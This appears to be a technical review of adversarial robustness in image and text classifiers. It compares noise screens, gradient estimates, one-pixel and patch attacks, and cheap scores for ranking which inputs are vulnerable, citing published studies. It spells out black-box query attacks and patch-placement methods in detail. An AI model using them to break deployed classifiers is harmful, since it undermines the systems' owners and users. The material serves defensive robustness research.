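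If raising a pixel tends to raise the margin, the products are positive on average. For a linear margin with gradient *g*, their mean is *s*²*g*_i, so *ĝ*_i estimates the slope for that coordinate. The trouble is that all the other coordinates move the margin too. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of about *s*‖*g*‖, which gives *ĝ*_i a standard error of about ‖*g*‖/√*N*. The coordinate therefore stands out by *z* standard errors only when

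*N* > *z*² ‖*g*‖² / *g*_i²

With 3,072 coordinates, *z* should be about 4. At *z* = 3, around eight coordinates with no effect at all would pass by chance.

| Coordinate's share of the squared gradient length | Copies needed at *z* = 4 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 160 |
| 1% | 1,600 |
| 1/3,072 (even spread, CIFAR-10 image) | 49,000 |
| 1/150,528 (even spread, colour image of 224 by 224) | 2.4 million |

This design is good at finding a few dominant coordinates among thousands. When the sensitivity is spread out, the number of passes it needs grows in proportion to the dimension, and it takes fewer passes to nudge each value once and record the change. This method, called finite differences, takes 3,073 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and is exact if the margin is linear. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free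 Optimization* that random directions also need a number of samples proportional to the dimension, with larger constants than finite differences. They concluded that random directions have no advantage in standard optimization algorithms.

Whole-image noise is also a poor way to rank large blocks. It takes roughly 2,600 copies to measure the sensitivity of sixteen equal blocks to within 10%, compared with 800 for noise in one block at a time. Whole-image noise needs more copies because the errors of 192 separate slopes add up within each block.

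Unlike finite differences, the correlation method still gives a meaningful result when the margin isn't smooth. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that for Gaussian noise, the covariance between a coordinate and the output, divided by the noise variance, equals the gradient averaged over the noisy copies. (Uniform noise gives a similar average, with more weight on copies where that coordinate moved little.) The estimate therefore still works when the pipeline rounds its input, provided the noise is wider than the rounding step. Their bound on the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the dimension *d* when averaging true gradients, but as *d* log *d* when estimating the same average from outputs alone. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than these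 bounds, and the one with gradients converged faster.

Attackers use the same estimator with few samples. *AutoZOOM* (2018) averages over random directions because the input to one ImageNet network has about 270,000 dimensions, too many to estimate one by one. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) queries the classifier in pairs, once with a noise vector added and once with it subtracted, and weights the vector by the difference between the two outputs. Pairing cancels any effect that is the same in both directions, including most of the effect of curvature.

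A gradient estimate can be accurate enough for an attack but too noisy to show which positions are vulnerable. The cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one is about 1/√(1 + *d*/*N*), or 0.18 for 100 copies of a CIFAR-10 image. A step along the estimate therefore lowers the margin 18% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. That is about ten times as much as a step in a typical random direction, and an attacker can take many such steps. But if the sensitivity is spread evenly, the error in each coordinate is more than five times as large as the slope, so a picture of the estimated slopes would look like static.

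### From coarse blocks to single pixels

A coarse-to-fine search avoids testing every small region. It scores the sixteen 8-by-8 blocks, keeps the two most vulnerable, splits each into four, and scores the eight smaller blocks. Three rounds of splitting reduce the blocks to single pixels. At 50 copies per block, this takes 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 passes, compared with 51,200 for testing all 1,024 pixels separately.

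On an image this small, finite differences would need about 3,000 passes to cover every value, so the search saves little by using 2,000. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the search still uses 2,000 passes to narrow sixteen 56-by-56 blocks down to 7-by-7 squares, while finite differences would need about 150,000 to cover every value.

The search can drop the most sensitive pixel in the first round. Suppose one block contains a single value with a slope of 3 and negligible slopes elsewhere, while another contains 64 values with slopes of 0.5. Their squared gradient lengths are about 9 and 16, so the second block ranks higher even though each of its values is less sensitive. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by computing a gradient-based score for every pixel at four scales, using squares 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide centred on it. In their two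 example maps, the vulnerable areas were mostly in or around the object and grew with the scale. For two other images, they slightly altered the top-ranked pixel and the prediction changed significantly, but they had chosen images that already had high sensitivity scores.

Positions that matter only in combination are harder to find. Suppose a network recognizes a cat by either of two features in different blocks, and the margin equals the strength of the stronger feature minus 0.5. Both features have a strength of 1, and noise in a block erases its feature half the time. Noise in one block never changes the margin, because the other feature remains. Noise in both blocks flips the label of a quarter of the copies. A search that starts with single blocks gives both a score of zero and discards them. Testing all 120 pairs of blocks would find the combination, but takes 6,000 passes at 50 copies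 per pair.

A test that takes less computation is to add noise to one block at a time, sum the resulting variances in the margin, and compare that sum with the variance from adding noise to the whole input. The two are equal if the margin is linear. If the sum is much smaller, some blocks probably matter in combination.

### Words in a text

A screen for text can't change a word by a small random amount, so it has to delete the word or replace it with another. Replacing each word of a 40-word film review with 20 random alternatives takes 800 forward passes. Deleting each word once takes 40 passes and gives a rougher ranking of the words by how much they matter, which is usually called word importance.

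*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares search algorithms for attacks on text classifiers. It recommends altering words in order of importance when time is short or the text is long. Otherwise it recommends beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step, or particle swarm optimization, which moves a population of candidates towards the best ones found. Both are better suited to words that matter jointly. In "a dull, tedious film", for example, the review stays negative unless both adjectives are replaced.

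They also warn that researchers often changed the set of allowed replacements and the search algorithm together, so it is impossible to tell which one improved the results. The set of allowed replacements also matters for random replacement. If words are drawn from the whole dictionary, a high flip rate may only mean that the sentence's meaning depends on the replaced word. The replacements have to be synonyms if the goal is to find words where a harmless change alters the label.

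### Changing one pixel

The earliest single-pixel study in effect used a region-wise screen with regions of one pixel. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked pixels at random, replaced each one's value with a constant of the same sign, and called the pixel critical if the label changed. They tested 1,000 images from each of four datasets, trying half as many random pixels as each image contained. With the largest constant, 100, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images were critical.

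That figure is weak evidence about real images. A value of 100 is far outside the range of a valid input, as they acknowledge for some of their settings. Also, when four in five pixels change the label, there isn't much left to rank. They found fewer critical pixels in MNIST, where most pixels are background, and in STL10, with its 96-by-96 images. For ImageNet, they changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, with up to 5,000 tries per image.

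The improved attack keeps the altered values in range. It starts with a random tenth of the pixels, perturbs each one separately, and alters those whose perturbation most lowers the probability of the true class. The next round tries only pixels in small squares around the ones just altered, on the assumption that the neighbours of a sensitive pixel are likely to be sensitive too. On ImageNet, the attack changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average.

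Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested that assumption on CIFAR-10. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, to search for a position and a colour that together change the label. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change to a pixel chosen at random from the whole image, and to one of the eight pixels next to the original.

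| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack (share of 5,000 images) | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel (share of successful attacks) | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel (share of successful attacks) | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Moving the change by one pixel makes it fail about two times in three. The 31.3% for ResNet doesn't mean that neighbouring pixels work almost as well as the original, because the rows have different denominators. But a neighbour is still seven to ten times as likely to work as a random pixel. Vargas and Su attribute this to receptive fields, the small patches of the image that units in a convolutional layer take as input. Adjacent pixels feed many of the same units.

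This supports coarse-to-fine search down to blocks a few pixels wide. The rates for random pixels probably understate how many pixels are vulnerable, because the colour was chosen for a different position and another colour might have worked.

### Testing a patch at every position

An adversarial patch is a small square picture designed to change a classifier's label for an image when pasted onto it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) introduces PatchMap, a benchmark that varies only the position of each patch. It uses ten ready-made patches at three sizes, 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, and moves them across ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels in steps of two pixels. A standard ResNet-50 classifies every resulting image.

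Testing 50,000 images at 12,544 positions each, with every planned patch and size, would take about 19 billion forward passes. The paper reports running about 110 million. A complete map covers every position for one combination of image, patch and size, so 110 million passes are enough for only about 8,800 of the 1.5 million planned maps.

The next table shows how often two of the patches changed a correct label. A separate segmentation network labels each pixel as object or background, and "guided" placement puts the patch where its confidence in "object" is highest. "Best" counts an image if the patch changes the label at any position.

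| Patch on ResNet-50 | Random | Guided | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 pixels | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Plate", 25 pixels | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| "Electric guitar", 50 pixels | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| "Electric guitar", 25 pixels | 19% | 22% | 82% |

Even when the two patches were 10 pixels wide, or 0.2% of the image, they worked in at least one position on 69% and 71% of the images. Position clearly matters a lot, although it is unfair to compare the best of thousands of positions with a single random one. Placing the patch on the object closes only a small part of the gap between a random position and the best one. Kimhi and colleagues found that the most vulnerable positions were mostly on the object, but much of the object was no more vulnerable than other places.

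*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found better positions with Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with a network's internal activations to map the regions that support a class. Maps computed on one ResNet-50 determined where to place patches 32 pixels wide in attacks on six networks. On DenseNet-121, the patches produced the attacker's chosen label on 99.7% of images at the Grad-CAM position, 91.5% at the centre and 29.5% at a random position. The exception was the transformer ViT-B/32, where the patches succeeded on 33% of images at the Grad-CAM position and 98% at the centre.

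These results call for some caution. On ResNet-50, success rose from 5% at the centre to 98% at the Grad-CAM position, a far larger effect than any placement rule had in PatchMap. Kazoom and colleagues trained their patch-generating network using Grad-CAM placement, which may have favoured those positions. Their table also gives identical figures for two transformers under random placement, which looks like a copying error.

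Both studies used carefully designed patches, so neither shows whether random noise would find the same weak spots. PatchMap would be a good test, since anyone could rank an image's positions by region-wise noise and compare the ranking with the published map.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. Its attention layers compute how much information each token takes from every other token. A convolutional network instead spreads information gradually between neighbouring pixels.

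Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the two using pairs of networks of similar size, trained identically. They either applied ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen squares or used a gradient-based attack to rewrite one or more squares completely. The table shows the share of ImageNet images whose predicted label changed, among those both networks had classified correctly.

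| Altered squares, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 attacked | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 attacked | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The transformer looks safer than the other network under random corruption, but it is about twice as vulnerable to the attack. Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention. The transformer gives little weight to a randomly corrupted square, but an attacker can design a square that draws most of the attention. Region-wise noise therefore probably understates the damage that an attack on one square can do to a transformer. Randomly corrupting only four squares hardly changed either network's predictions, so a screen of single squares should record the margin instead of counting changed predictions.

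Attacks on ResNet-18 worked best near the centre of the image, even when the object was in a corner, perhaps because central pixels affect more of the network's units. Attacks on the transformer DeiT-tiny had similar success at every position, even when the object was in the centre, so ranking positions may be of little use for that model.

Alignment with the grid of squares matters for transformers. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished attack on DeiT-tiny one pixel sideways, it worked about 2% of the time, but when they moved it 16 pixels, exactly onto the next square, it worked about 29% of the time. A screen of a transformer should therefore use blocks that match its squares. On ResNet-18, a finished attack worked less than 1% of the time after any move. This doesn't contradict the one-pixel study, because a finely tuned pattern of 256 pixels is much easier to disrupt than a change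 to a single pixel.

Less is known about how single-pixel changes affect transformers. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examine 32 studies published since 2017 and criticize the field's reliance on small, simple datasets. They list the specific weaknesses of transformers as one of the priorities for future work.

### When the gradient points elsewhere

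Gradients can miss the region that causes an error, so a gradient map is not a reliable check on a noise-based map. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, pasted each of 28 adversarial patches into the bottom right corner of 100 images. The patches covered 2% of the image and none of the main object. They then followed the gradient to change each image until Inception v3 predicted the original class again, added up the changes to each pixel, and looked for the patch-sized window with the most change.

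That window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the patch type and scoring method. A randomly placed window would overlap it about 2.7% of the time, so most gradient maps were worse than chance at locating the patch. In many cases the gradient strengthened features of the original object and left the patch almost unchanged.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar check on their attacked squares, each covering 0.5% of the image. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the attacked square in 0.17% of cases for ResNet-50 and 8.3% for DeiT-small. Gradients are more informative for the transformer, but the largest one still usually falls outside the square.

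Both checks used images that already contained the patch, so they don't show how well the gradient of a clean image predicts where a patch would work. That gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes, but a patch replaces everything in its region, and the network may respond quite differently.

Attacking one region at a time measures each region's vulnerability more directly. For sixteen blocks, one twenty-step PGD run on each takes about 960 forward-pass equivalents, only slightly more than the 800 passes of the region-wise noise screen. A model owner with access to gradients can therefore rank the blocks by how small a change inside each one alters the label, and has little reason to use noise unless there are many more regions.

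## How the screen compares with other cheap scores

Anyone who can see a classifier's logits can rank inputs by margin with one forward pass per input. A noise screen needs one pass for every noisy copy, and the extra passes are worthwhile only if they rank the inputs better or work where scores that need less compute fail.

### The cost of each score

The table counts a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, which makes each PGD step cost three.

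| Score | Cost per input | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Margin or softmax confidence | 1 | Logits or probabilities |
| Margin divided by gradient length, one rival class | 3 | Gradients |
| The same for all nine rivals in CIFAR-10 | 19 | Gradients |
| One-step attack, one step size | 4 | Gradients |
| One-step attack, ten step sizes | 13 | Gradients |
| 50 noisy copies | 50 | Labels |
| PGD with 100 steps | 300 | Gradients |

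Checking more rival classes takes more compute because each needs its own backward pass, although they all share one forward pass. Checking every rival among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 2,000 units, so it makes sense to check only the few with the highest logits. A one-step attack computes the gradient once, then runs one forward pass per step size to see whether the label has changed.

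For a small network, the running time of these scores hardly matters. Han and colleagues took almost 20 minutes to run 10,000 noisy copies of each of 50 CIFAR-10 images through a ResNet-18, processing the copies one at a time. In batches, the same 500,000 forward passes took 35 seconds. At that speed, a screen with 50 copies of all 10,000 test images also takes 35 seconds, and a 100-step PGD attack on every image takes about three and a half minutes, so the screen would save only about three minutes. It becomes useful with a much larger network, millions of inputs or a more thorough attack. For example, a PGD attack with ten random starts at each of ten radii would take nearly six hours on the same images.

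### Predicting the flip rate from gradients

Han and colleagues developed two estimators that predict an input's flip rate without counting flips. The simpler one, the Taylor estimator, treats every nearby boundary as flat:

1. For each rival class *i*, compute the gap *g*_i between the logit of the predicted class and the logit of the rival, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the gap by the length of its gradient. The result, *D*_i, is the estimated distance to the boundary with that rival.
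3. Compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients, and collect the cosines in a matrix *K*.
4. Estimate the flip rate as 1 − Φ_K(*D*₁/*s*, *D*₂/*s*, …), where Φ_K is the probability that normal variables with correlations *K* all stay below the listed limits.

Suppose two rival classes have boundaries at distances of 0.3 and 0.5, and the noise scale is 0.2. Dividing these distances by the noise scale gives limits of 1.5 and 2.5. The estimated flip rate is 7.3% if the boundaries are at right angles, and 6.7% if they are parallel and face the same way. Someone who wants only the boundary distance can stop after the second step and take the smallest *D*_i, which is the "margin divided by gradient length" in the cost table.

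The other estimator averages the gaps and gradients over several noisy copies before doing the same calculation. It is called MMSE, for minimum mean squared error, because the averages define the linear approximation with the smallest mean squared error over the region the noise reaches. Its estimate settles after about five copies, whereas counting flips takes about 10,000, because each copy provides a full set of gaps and gradients rather than only a yes or no.

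These are the runtimes for 50 CIFAR-10 images at a noise scale of 0.1:

| Method | CPU, one copy at a time | Graphics processor, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 noisy copies | 1 h 41 min | 35 s |
| 100 noisy copies | 59 s | 1 s |
| MMSE, five copies | 41 s | 2 s |
| Taylor | 8 s | under 1 s |
| Softmax confidence | 1 s | under 1 s |

On the CPU, Taylor was about 760 times as fast as using 10,000 noisy copies, and MMSE was about 150 times as fast. The paper's text reports speed-ups of only 35 and 17 times, which match the batched GPU runs. The CPU figures better reflect the amount of computation, because the batched runs were so short that rounding to whole seconds distorts the ratios.

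Both comparisons overstate the time a noise screen needs, because a ranking doesn't need 10,000 copies of each image. At the CPU's speed, 50 copies of each would take about 30 seconds, which is less time than MMSE took and about four times as long as Taylor took.

Han and colleagues compared the estimates with flip rates from 10,000 noisy copies. MMSE came closest, followed by Taylor and then softmax confidence. The MMSE and Taylor estimators became less accurate as the noise grew, but more slowly for networks trained to have small gradients.

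Softmax confidence did badly for a reason that is visible in the formulas. With many classes Φ_K is slow to compute, so the paper also offers an approximation to the probability that the label survives the noise:

1 / (1 + exp(−*D*₁/*s*) + exp(−*D*₂/*s*) + …)

Softmax confidence has exactly this form, with the raw gaps *g*_i in place of *D*_i/*s*. It leaves out the slopes, so an input with a large gap looks safe even if the network's output changes steeply enough to put the boundary close by. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, confidence and the MMSE estimate were not strongly correlated. The correlation was higher in networks with smaller gradients, but still mild.

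### Telling high scorers from low scorers

A test in the same paper seems to favour the noise-based score by a wide margin. For each CIFAR-10 class, Han and colleagues took the 25 images with the highest MMSE scores and the 25 with the lowest, 500 images in all. They trained a small convolutional network on 90% of them to tell the two groups apart, and it got 92% of the remaining images right. When they chose the groups by softmax confidence instead, the same kind of network got 58% right. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images, the figures were 74% for MMSE and 55% for softmax confidence.

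The CIFAR-10 test set had only about 50 images, so 58% is about 29 correct answers, which guessing could produce. The gap between the two scores is still too large to be luck, so images with high and low predicted flip rates do look different. Those with low predicted rates tended to have neutral colours and an object that blended into its background, while those with high rates were bright, with strong contrast.

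This is weak evidence that the noise-based score finds vulnerable inputs. A score that measured only an image's brightness would do very well on this test, because a small network could easily learn to separate bright images from dark ones. The experiment did not attack any images, so we can't tell from it which of the two scores better predicts attack results.

### When the plain margin is enough

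An input's margin equals its distance to the boundary multiplied by the margin's average slope along the way. If that slope is about the same for every input, sorting inputs by margin also sorts them by distance, without noise or gradients.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one closer to the boundary also has the smaller margin. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the margin to be a perfect detector, meaning that for every radius, some margin threshold separates the inputs whose predicted class an attacker can change within that radius from those that are safe. If even one pair violates the condition, the detector fails at any radius between the two inputs' boundary distances. Only the closer input is vulnerable at that radius, but it has the larger margin, so any threshold that flags it also flags the safe one.

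No real network is likely to meet this condition exactly, so they measured how close 47 robustly trained networks come. They estimated boundary distances with FAB, a gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. They compared the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A correlation of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs are in the right order. The last column shows how many safe images a threshold set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones also flags.

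| Networks | Radius | Kendall correlation | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, two other networks | 8/255 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 83% and 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | 0.5, Euclidean | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

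Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 images are vulnerable. If the threshold flags 18% of the safe images, an owner can find 95% of the vulnerable ones by attacking about 3,700 images. If it flags 83% of the safe images, the owner has to attack 8,600, which is little better than the 9,500 needed with a random order.

If boundary distances and slopes vary independently, and both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, these correlations indicate how uneven the slopes are. A correlation of 0.75 means that slopes vary about 0.4 times as much as distances, and a correlation of 0.28 means that they vary about twice as much as distances.

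Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the margin works when a network's layers preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. They add that limiting how steep a network can be isn't enough, because slopes below the limit can still differ between inputs. Both networks that failed came from training methods that try to enlarge boundary distances directly. The training methods may not be the cause, since a Euclidean network from one of them reached a correlation of 0.66.

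You can't tell from a network's robustness whether its margin is reliable. One of the two networks whose margin failed classified 63.9% of images correctly under attack, more than all but two of the other CIFAR-10 networks in the maximum-change tests. Attacking a few hundred random inputs is enough to check the margin, because the correlation hardly changed with the number of images in the sample.

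All 47 networks had some training against attack, so these results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

### One-step attacks and learned predictors

A one-step attack needs little extra computation to follow the gradient and measure how far the input has to move before its label changes. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) ranked images by the smallest successful fast gradient sign step and compared this ranking with the one from eight-step PGD, using three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Spearman's rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.95. The ranking also agreed well with the one from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is designed to find very small changes, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95.

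Spearman correlations tend to be higher than Kendall correlations. For bell-shaped data, a Spearman correlation of 0.84 to 0.95 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.65 to 0.81, which is about the same range as for the margin in most robustly trained networks. But eight PGD steps are a fairly weak attack, and both methods follow the gradients of the same network, so misleading gradients could make both rank the inputs wrongly in the same way. Even so, at about 13 units with ten step sizes, a one-step attack is a strong competitor to 50 noisy copies.

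Another option is to attack some inputs and train a small network to predict the results for the rest. Ngnawé and colleagues did this for the two networks whose margins had failed. They trained the predictor on estimated boundary distances for 5,000 images, using the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer as input. The predictor raised the Kendall correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. To catch 95% of the vulnerable images, it flagged 51% and 33% of the safe ones, down from 83% for both networks.

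The predictor uses most of its compute at the start. If each attack takes as much compute as 300 forward passes, 5,000 attacks take as much as running 50 noisy copies of each of 30,000 inputs. After that, scoring a new input takes little more than one forward pass, so the predictor suits a service that has to assess inputs continuously.

Raina and Gales tried a harder version, in which the predictor has no access to the target network. They trained predictors on the hidden activations of three other networks and averaged the results to find "attackable" images, those whose label changed within a set distance. For comparison, they ranked images by the target's softmax confidence and by the average confidence of the three other networks. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

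| F1 score for finding attackable images | Target's confidence | Other networks' confidence | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-step distances | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, one-step distances | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD distances | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD distances | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The predictor gains little over the other networks' confidence, which needs no attacks. F1 scores are also hard to judge without knowing what fraction of the images are attackable. Flagging every image scores 0.67 if half are attackable and 0.86 if three quarters are, so some of these results may be barely better than no ranking. The predictor was worse than confidence at picking out the most robust CIFAR-10 images, with an F1 of 0.44 against 0.50 when distances came from the one-step attack.

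### What software testers have found

Software testers face a similar problem when they have many unlabelled inputs and can label only a few. They want to label the inputs that the model gets wrong, so their studies measure how well a score finds mistakes. The noise screen is meant to find correctly classified inputs near the boundary, but the two tasks overlap because a model makes many of its mistakes there.

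Two large comparisons from 2026 include scores that take a single forward pass. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 existing methods for ordering inputs on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. The margin and the entropy of the softmax probabilities had an average rank of 5.8. The more recent specialized methods did no better, with ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, although they generally needed more information and computation.

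Their own method, DuFP, did best, with an average rank of 1.2. It compares an input's hidden activations with those of the training examples in each class. It gives the input a high score if another class is about as common as the predicted class among similar examples, or if few training examples of the predicted class resemble the input. The table shows how early each order placed the mistakes. A random order scores about 50%, and the best possible score is 100% minus half the error rate.

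| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, margin | 83.9% | 77.2% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| Clean, DuFP | 87.5% | 78.8% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Adversarial, margin | 51.7% | 49.8% | 50.4% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, DuFP | 66.8% | 55.6% | 65.8% | 85.1% |

In the adversarial versions, half of the images had already been attacked, and on three of the four datasets the margin did no better than chance. This is probably because many attacks continue past the boundary and leave the altered image with a large margin in the wrong class. A noise screen probably has the same weakness, because noise rarely changes the label of an image deep inside the wrong class. Neither score is a good way to detect images that have already been attacked.

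In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between uncertainty scores and the best alternative. They compared 15 methods in 22 classification settings, covering handwritten digits, film reviews and Android apps, and chose 50 to 200 inputs each time. On average, a random selection of 125 inputs included about 16 that the classifier got wrong. Entropy and a similar score called DeepGini found 59 each. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which compares an input's distance to training examples of its predicted class with its distance to other classes, found 105 but took more than ten times as long.

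Li and colleagues found that surprise scores, including a version of DSA, ranked inputs barely better than chance on most datasets. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' results, probably because the two studies used the scores differently. Zhang and colleagues picked the inputs with the highest surprise, while Li and colleagues chose inputs to cover the whole range of surprise values, which mixes ordinary inputs with unusual ones.

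### When noise is worth its cost

Of the scores compared here, only the margin and the one-step attack have direct evidence that they rank inputs much as a multi-step attack does. None of these studies ranked inputs by flip rate and then attacked them, so the case for noise depends mainly on the flat-boundary theory and on what each score requires.

If a service returns only labels, the flip rate is the only score in the cost table that works. Someone with training data for the same task can instead train a few networks and use their average confidence. In Raina and Gales's tests, this did about as well as the target's own confidence, and sometimes better, and it needs no queries to the target.

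Noise also makes sense when the logits are available but the gradients are missing or useless, though the plain margin is still the first thing to try. The margin has no sampling error, but it puts inputs in the wrong order if their slopes differ. A flip rate avoids that problem but has sampling error. With 50 copies, for inputs 1.6 to 2 noise scales from a flat boundary, this is equivalent to an error of nearly 20% in the distance. So if slopes vary by less than about 20% between inputs, the margin orders them at least as well with one forward pass per input instead of 50. If slopes vary more, the margin-spread score cuts the error to about 10% with the same 50 copies.

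An owner with working gradients seldom needs noise. If a trial attack on a few hundred inputs shows that the margin ranks their vulnerability poorly, the owner can divide the margin by the gradient length or run a one-step attack. Either takes less compute than running 50 noisy copies, provided there are few rival classes to check. Noise is then mainly useful as a check that doesn't depend on the gradients. Using it only on the fifth of the inputs with the smallest margins reduces the average to 11 forward passes per input, but this misses any vulnerable input with a large margin and a steep slope, which is the kind that the margin gets wrong.

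## Where the ranking misleads

Most of the screen's mistakes are on inputs whose flip rate doesn't match their distance from the decision boundary, and many of the mistakes leave a sign that a user can check.

### Errors that noise almost never hits

Suppose the wrong class near a CIFAR-10 image fills a cone that opens away from the image, with its tip 0.1 from the image. The half-angle of a cone is the angle between its axis and its side, so a half-angle of 90 degrees gives a flat boundary. These are the flip rates for Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.1:

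| Half-angle of the cone | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 90° (flat boundary) | 15.9% |
| 89° | 2.5% |
| 88° | 0.17% |
| 85° | 3 in a billion |
| 80° | less than 1 in 10²⁵ |

The boundary distance is 0.1 in every row, so an attacker needs the same small change each time. Noise practically never lands in a cone with a half-angle of 85 degrees, even though the cone would look nearly flat in a two-dimensional picture. A noisy copy moves about 5.5 sideways, and at that distance from the axis, the cone's side is another 5.5 / tan 85° = 0.48 farther along the axis, or nearly five noise scales. In thousands of dimensions, a region of wrong labels can have almost no volume even if it looks wide.

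It is harder to show how often real networks have such regions. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) drew up to 700,000 random noise vectors for each correctly classified image and checked whether any of them changed the label. For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, random noise changed the label of far fewer images than gradient attacks did, except when the allowed change was large. But a flat boundary would produce this gap too. At a maximum change of 8/255, 700,000 draws of uniform noise have an even chance of crossing a flat boundary only if it is within 0.086 of the image. An attacker with the same limit can reach a typical flat boundary 16 times as far away on CIFAR-10, and more than 100 times as far away on ImageNet. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions, but this is also true of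 a flat boundary.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measured something closer to the width of the cone. Their "adversarial sparsity" measures how hard it is to find a successful attack when the search can use only some directions. This measure revealed differences between robust models that accuracy under attack did not, so the amount of error around an input is a separate property from whether an attack exists.

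A user with the logits can often detect a boundary that bends away from the input, because noise then raises the average margin. In the 85-degree example, if the margin is proportional to how far a copy falls short of the cone along the cone's axis, the noisy copies have an average margin nearly six times that of the clean image.

### Two inputs in the wrong order

Suppose image A has the 85-degree cone at a distance of 0.1, and image B has a flat boundary at 0.25. With a noise scale of 0.1, the label flips on 0.6% of B's noisy copies and on about three in a billion of A's. The screen therefore ranks B as more vulnerable, even though A is 2.5 times closer to an error.

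Weaker noise restores the right order only below a noise scale of about 0.031. At that scale each image flips on about three copies in 10¹⁶, so no practical number of copies would reveal the order. The margin-spread score does better because it doesn't need any copy to land in the cone. With the margin described above, it puts A at 0.10 and B at 0.25.

Someone who sees only labels can look for this ranking error by running the screen at two noise scales. For an image with an 88-degree cone at 0.1, doubling the noise scale from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the flip rate from 0.17% to 0.7%. With a flat boundary and the same initial flip rate, it would rise to 7%. An input whose flip rate grows much more slowly than the flat-boundary formula predicts may be closer to an error than its rank suggests. This check can't flag inputs that don't flip at either scale, so some of them need a direct attack.

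### From random noise to the direction of an attack

Rossolini's main experiment covers the range between random noise and a deliberate attack. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Attack the image, and let *v* be the direction of the resulting change, as a vector of length one.
2. Draw Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and add κ·*v* to it. The number κ is called the concentration parameter.
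3. Rescale the sum to the same size as the attack, in the attack's own norm, and add it to the image.
4. Repeat this 256 times and record the share of copies that the network misclassifies.

At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and as κ grows it converges on the attack. If noise centered on an attack's direction causes many errors even at a low κ, then fairly random noise can also expose the weakness the attack exploits. If errors appear only at a high κ, the attack depends on a very specific direction.

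With a flat boundary, κ has a simple meaning. It shifts every copy by κ noise scales in the direction of the attack, so the share of errors is about

Φ(κ*c* − *D*/*s*)

where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the attack's direction and the shortest path to the boundary. An image ten noise scales from the boundary practically never flips under random noise. If the attack points straight at the boundary, half of the copies flip at κ = 10. If *c* is only 0.5, this takes κ = 20.

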